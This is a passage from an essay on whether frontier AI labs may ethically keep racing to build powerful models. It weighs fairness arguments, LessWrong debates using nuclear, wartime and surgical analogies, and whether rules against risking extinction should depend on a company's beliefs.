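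Fairness also matters when some labs hold back. Lyons compared voting with pushing a car uphill, and asked whether two men may stand aside if eight offer to help and six are enough. Glover answered that a man who stops pushing makes the others push harder, while a person who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. A lab that keeps racing does burden those that hold back, so it faces the complaint on either view. When OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in 2026, any rival that used those weeks to catch up made holding back a greater disadvantage for OpenAI.

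### The argument on LessWrong

Employees and critics of the labs have argued over the same questions in public. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin urged Anthropic's staff in 2025 to think for themselves instead of deferring to Amodei on politics. He wrote that dozens of them did capability work they would not have done at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because they thought having Anthropic at the frontier did good overall. He thought they were wrong about the good it did.

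One reader demanded a model with numbers. Another replied that some ethical considerations are hard to quantify, and suggested imagining how people would react if they understood what the labs were doing. The second reader expected "literal worldwide riots", and doubted that the rioters would stop if told that other companies had already put everyone's lives at risk.

Someone else asked whether people had rioted against the makers of nuclear weapons. The reply was that nuclear weapons are different because a country wants them to keep a rival from wiping it out, and once both sides have them, neither wants to use them. They were built in the hope that they would not be used, whereas AI companies make money by building and running ever larger systems. A later commenter imagined two bombs, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If they didn't go off, the first would cure cancer and the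 second would keep the peace by sitting unused. The commenter thought ordinary people would not condemn the maker of the first while forgiving the maker of the second.

The historical claim is only partly true. Frisch and Peierls did propose a bomb as a deterrent, but the United States used two within weeks of its first test. No country has used one in war since, so the contrast is more accurate for the later arsenals than for the Manhattan Project. The contrast also shows why deterrence is a poor model for a lab. A country can leave a warhead in its silo for decades and still deter an attack, but a lab has to train and run its systems to get anything from them, and it takes the risk again with each more capable model.

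Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter who helps to run LessWrong argued for a plain rule against building a machine that could cause extinction, or racing to build one first. Suppose an assassin plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. The commenter thought a court should still convict you of murder if you accepted. The commenter defended such rules partly by their consequences, since people are bad at predicting the effects of their actions and so do better by keeping certain rules even when breaking one looks beneficial.

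The commenter on the other side defended plans like Anthropic's in principle, without endorsing everything the company had done. The commenter argued that even the rule against killing has exceptions, since Allied soldiers were right to kill Nazi soldiers in the Second World War, and that a country shouldn't give up its nuclear weapons alone and leave itself exposed to others that have them. The commenter also argued that a lab's refusal to race differs from a person's refusal to murder, which spares the victim, because another lab may still kill everyone.

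The organiser answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him by a method slightly less likely to work. The defender instead compared the lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The organiser replied that a surgeon who operates on someone without consent does wrong. The organiser added that treating AI as inevitable lets its builders escape responsibility, like a general who says war is coming and the only question is how quickly it will end.

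The wartime comparison proves that the rule against killing has exceptions, but it doesn't show that the labs' case is one of them. An Allied soldier fired at enemy fighters, while a lab endangers not only its rivals' employees but billions of people who have no part in the race. Bombing that kills civilians would be a closer comparison. Even people who think such bombing is sometimes justified usually ask whether it was necessary and whether the harm to civilians was proportionate, and they expect a government to answer for the decision.

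The surgeon is a better comparison for the lab, because doctors may operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious and will otherwise die. But the public can answer through its governments and courts, and a lab has time to ask them. If a lab believes there is no time to ask permission, it should be able to explain what emergency still leaves it weeks to train a model.

Both commenters accepted that rules have exceptions and that results matter. The defender also conceded that anyone who pushed hard to build frontier AI would be highly reckless if they were the only one who could cause extinction and could simply stop. So the two disagree about whether the rivals' race changes what a lab may do, and who should decide when it does. The organiser worried that people who make exceptions when the stakes are highest can't be relied on to keep any rule. The defender replied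 that such rules developed in ordinary life and may fail in a situation this extreme.

We should also ask whom a rule of this kind would bind. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a person breaks it only if he believes the company he works for is fairly likely to cause great harm. On this view the rule applies to Evan Hubinger, who believes that AI could kill everyone, but not to Jensen Huang, who doesn't. This fits how we usually judge people, since a man who knowingly sells poison is worse than one who sells it believing it's medicine. But the rule would also reward a company for not looking into the danger, and impose the strictest duty on the labs that warn the public. A law that applied to everyone who trained a sufficiently powerful model would avoid both problems, because it wouldn't depend on what a company believed.
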